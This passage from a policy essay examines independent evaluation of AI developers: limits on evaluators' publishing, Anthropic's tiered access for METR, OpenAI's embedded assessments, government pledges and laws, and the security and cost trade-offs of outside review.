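Developers can also restrict what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The harm depends on the kind of control the developer has. In an invented example, 20% of 400 models have a serious problem. Evaluators review 100 models at random, 20 of which have the problem. They find it in 18 of those 20 and raise no false alarms. Developers then use whatever control they have to suppress all 18 findings.

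| Developers' control over reports | Chance of a problem after a favourable report | Chance of a problem if no report appears |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 20% |
| They can block reports, but readers know which models evaluators reviewed | 2% | 100% for a reviewed model, 20% for the rest |
| They can block reports, and reviews are secret | 2% | 25% |
| They can rewrite conclusions | 20% | 20% |

If a developer can rewrite an evaluator's conclusions, readers learn nothing from a favourable report. Letting the developer block a report does much less harm, as long as evaluators can announce that a review took place.

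Evaluators may also hold back without being told to. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report by METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack. The two groups stood by their findings and said that, apart from those redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they acknowledged that fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they drafted and edited the report. Persistence also helped the investigators. Their work grew from a planned two days to six, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

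### Pledges and laws by December 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports.

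Ten days later Anthropic announced terms for METR that were much closer to the promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Without approval, apart from redactions that the evaluator can challenge publicly | None named |
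| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees have desks and company hardware at Anthropic. They can access internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

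METR's later assessment of Anthropic's research pace gives a first indication of what readers gain from the right to publish. Its conclusion was less favourable than Anthropic's own public report, so the right had some practical value, but readers have to take much of the assessment on trust because Anthropic redacted parts of it.

OpenAI moved more slowly, and in November it described its own first phase of embedded assessments, by METR and three other groups. In October it had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. If the two are right, staff may tell evaluators less, whatever access the contracts provide.

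The White House accord of 29 September extends the idea to Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. Its signatories pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the one-page document doesn't specify how the reviews should work, and no law enforces it. In mid-November, Business Standard reported that much safety testing still took place inside the companies.

Illinois will require audits from 2028. Until then, developers can mostly choose whether to invite outside evaluators. According to NPR, the European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluation for large developers but does not require it. The American state laws on internal use rely mainly on reports that developers write themselves. Developers cannot refuse an audit that the law requires, but how much readers learn from it will still depend on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor can see and how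 much of the result becomes public.

### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers object that outsiders could reveal valuable secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive. Companies also worry that evaluators could take what they learn to a rival. Protections proposed in the talks Reuters describes included having company staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

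Both protections would make the evaluations less informative. Employees may speak less freely if a colleague is watching, and METR has asked for private interviews. An evaluator confined to one company also can't compare its practices with another's. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is less restrictive. The embedded team works separately, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's material. This protects most secrets, but not those that are needed as evidence, such as the amount of computing behind a model, which is useful both to competitors and to anyone judging how fast its developer is progressing.

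The security objection is that every additional person or system with deep access creates another way for a model or its data to leak. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) accepts this concern but argues that evaluators need privacy too. If a developer can watch an evaluator run private tasks, it can learn the tasks and train for them, which is the leak that Truong's group describes. Evaluators could partly meet the security objection by working on the developer's hardware, as METR's team does, but that makes their tests harder to hide from the developer.

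Outside evaluation also takes time. The 20 business days in AEF-1 are about four weeks, more than a third of the average gap between OpenAI's main releases in 2026. A company that waited that long before each release would fall behind one that did not, unless a law required both to wait. Embedded evaluators can shorten the delay by starting while the model is still in training.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) favours outside assessments "where appropriate", as a supplement to developers' own. This keeps costs down, but a developer that decides when an assessment is appropriate can skip the ones most likely to embarrass it. Rerunning a random sample of results would also limit costs, without giving developers that choice. If one in ten of a developer's published results were seriously wrong, an evaluator who reran 20 at random would have an 88% chance of finding at least one of the errors.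 The developer would not know which results would be rerun, so it would have a reason to get every one right.
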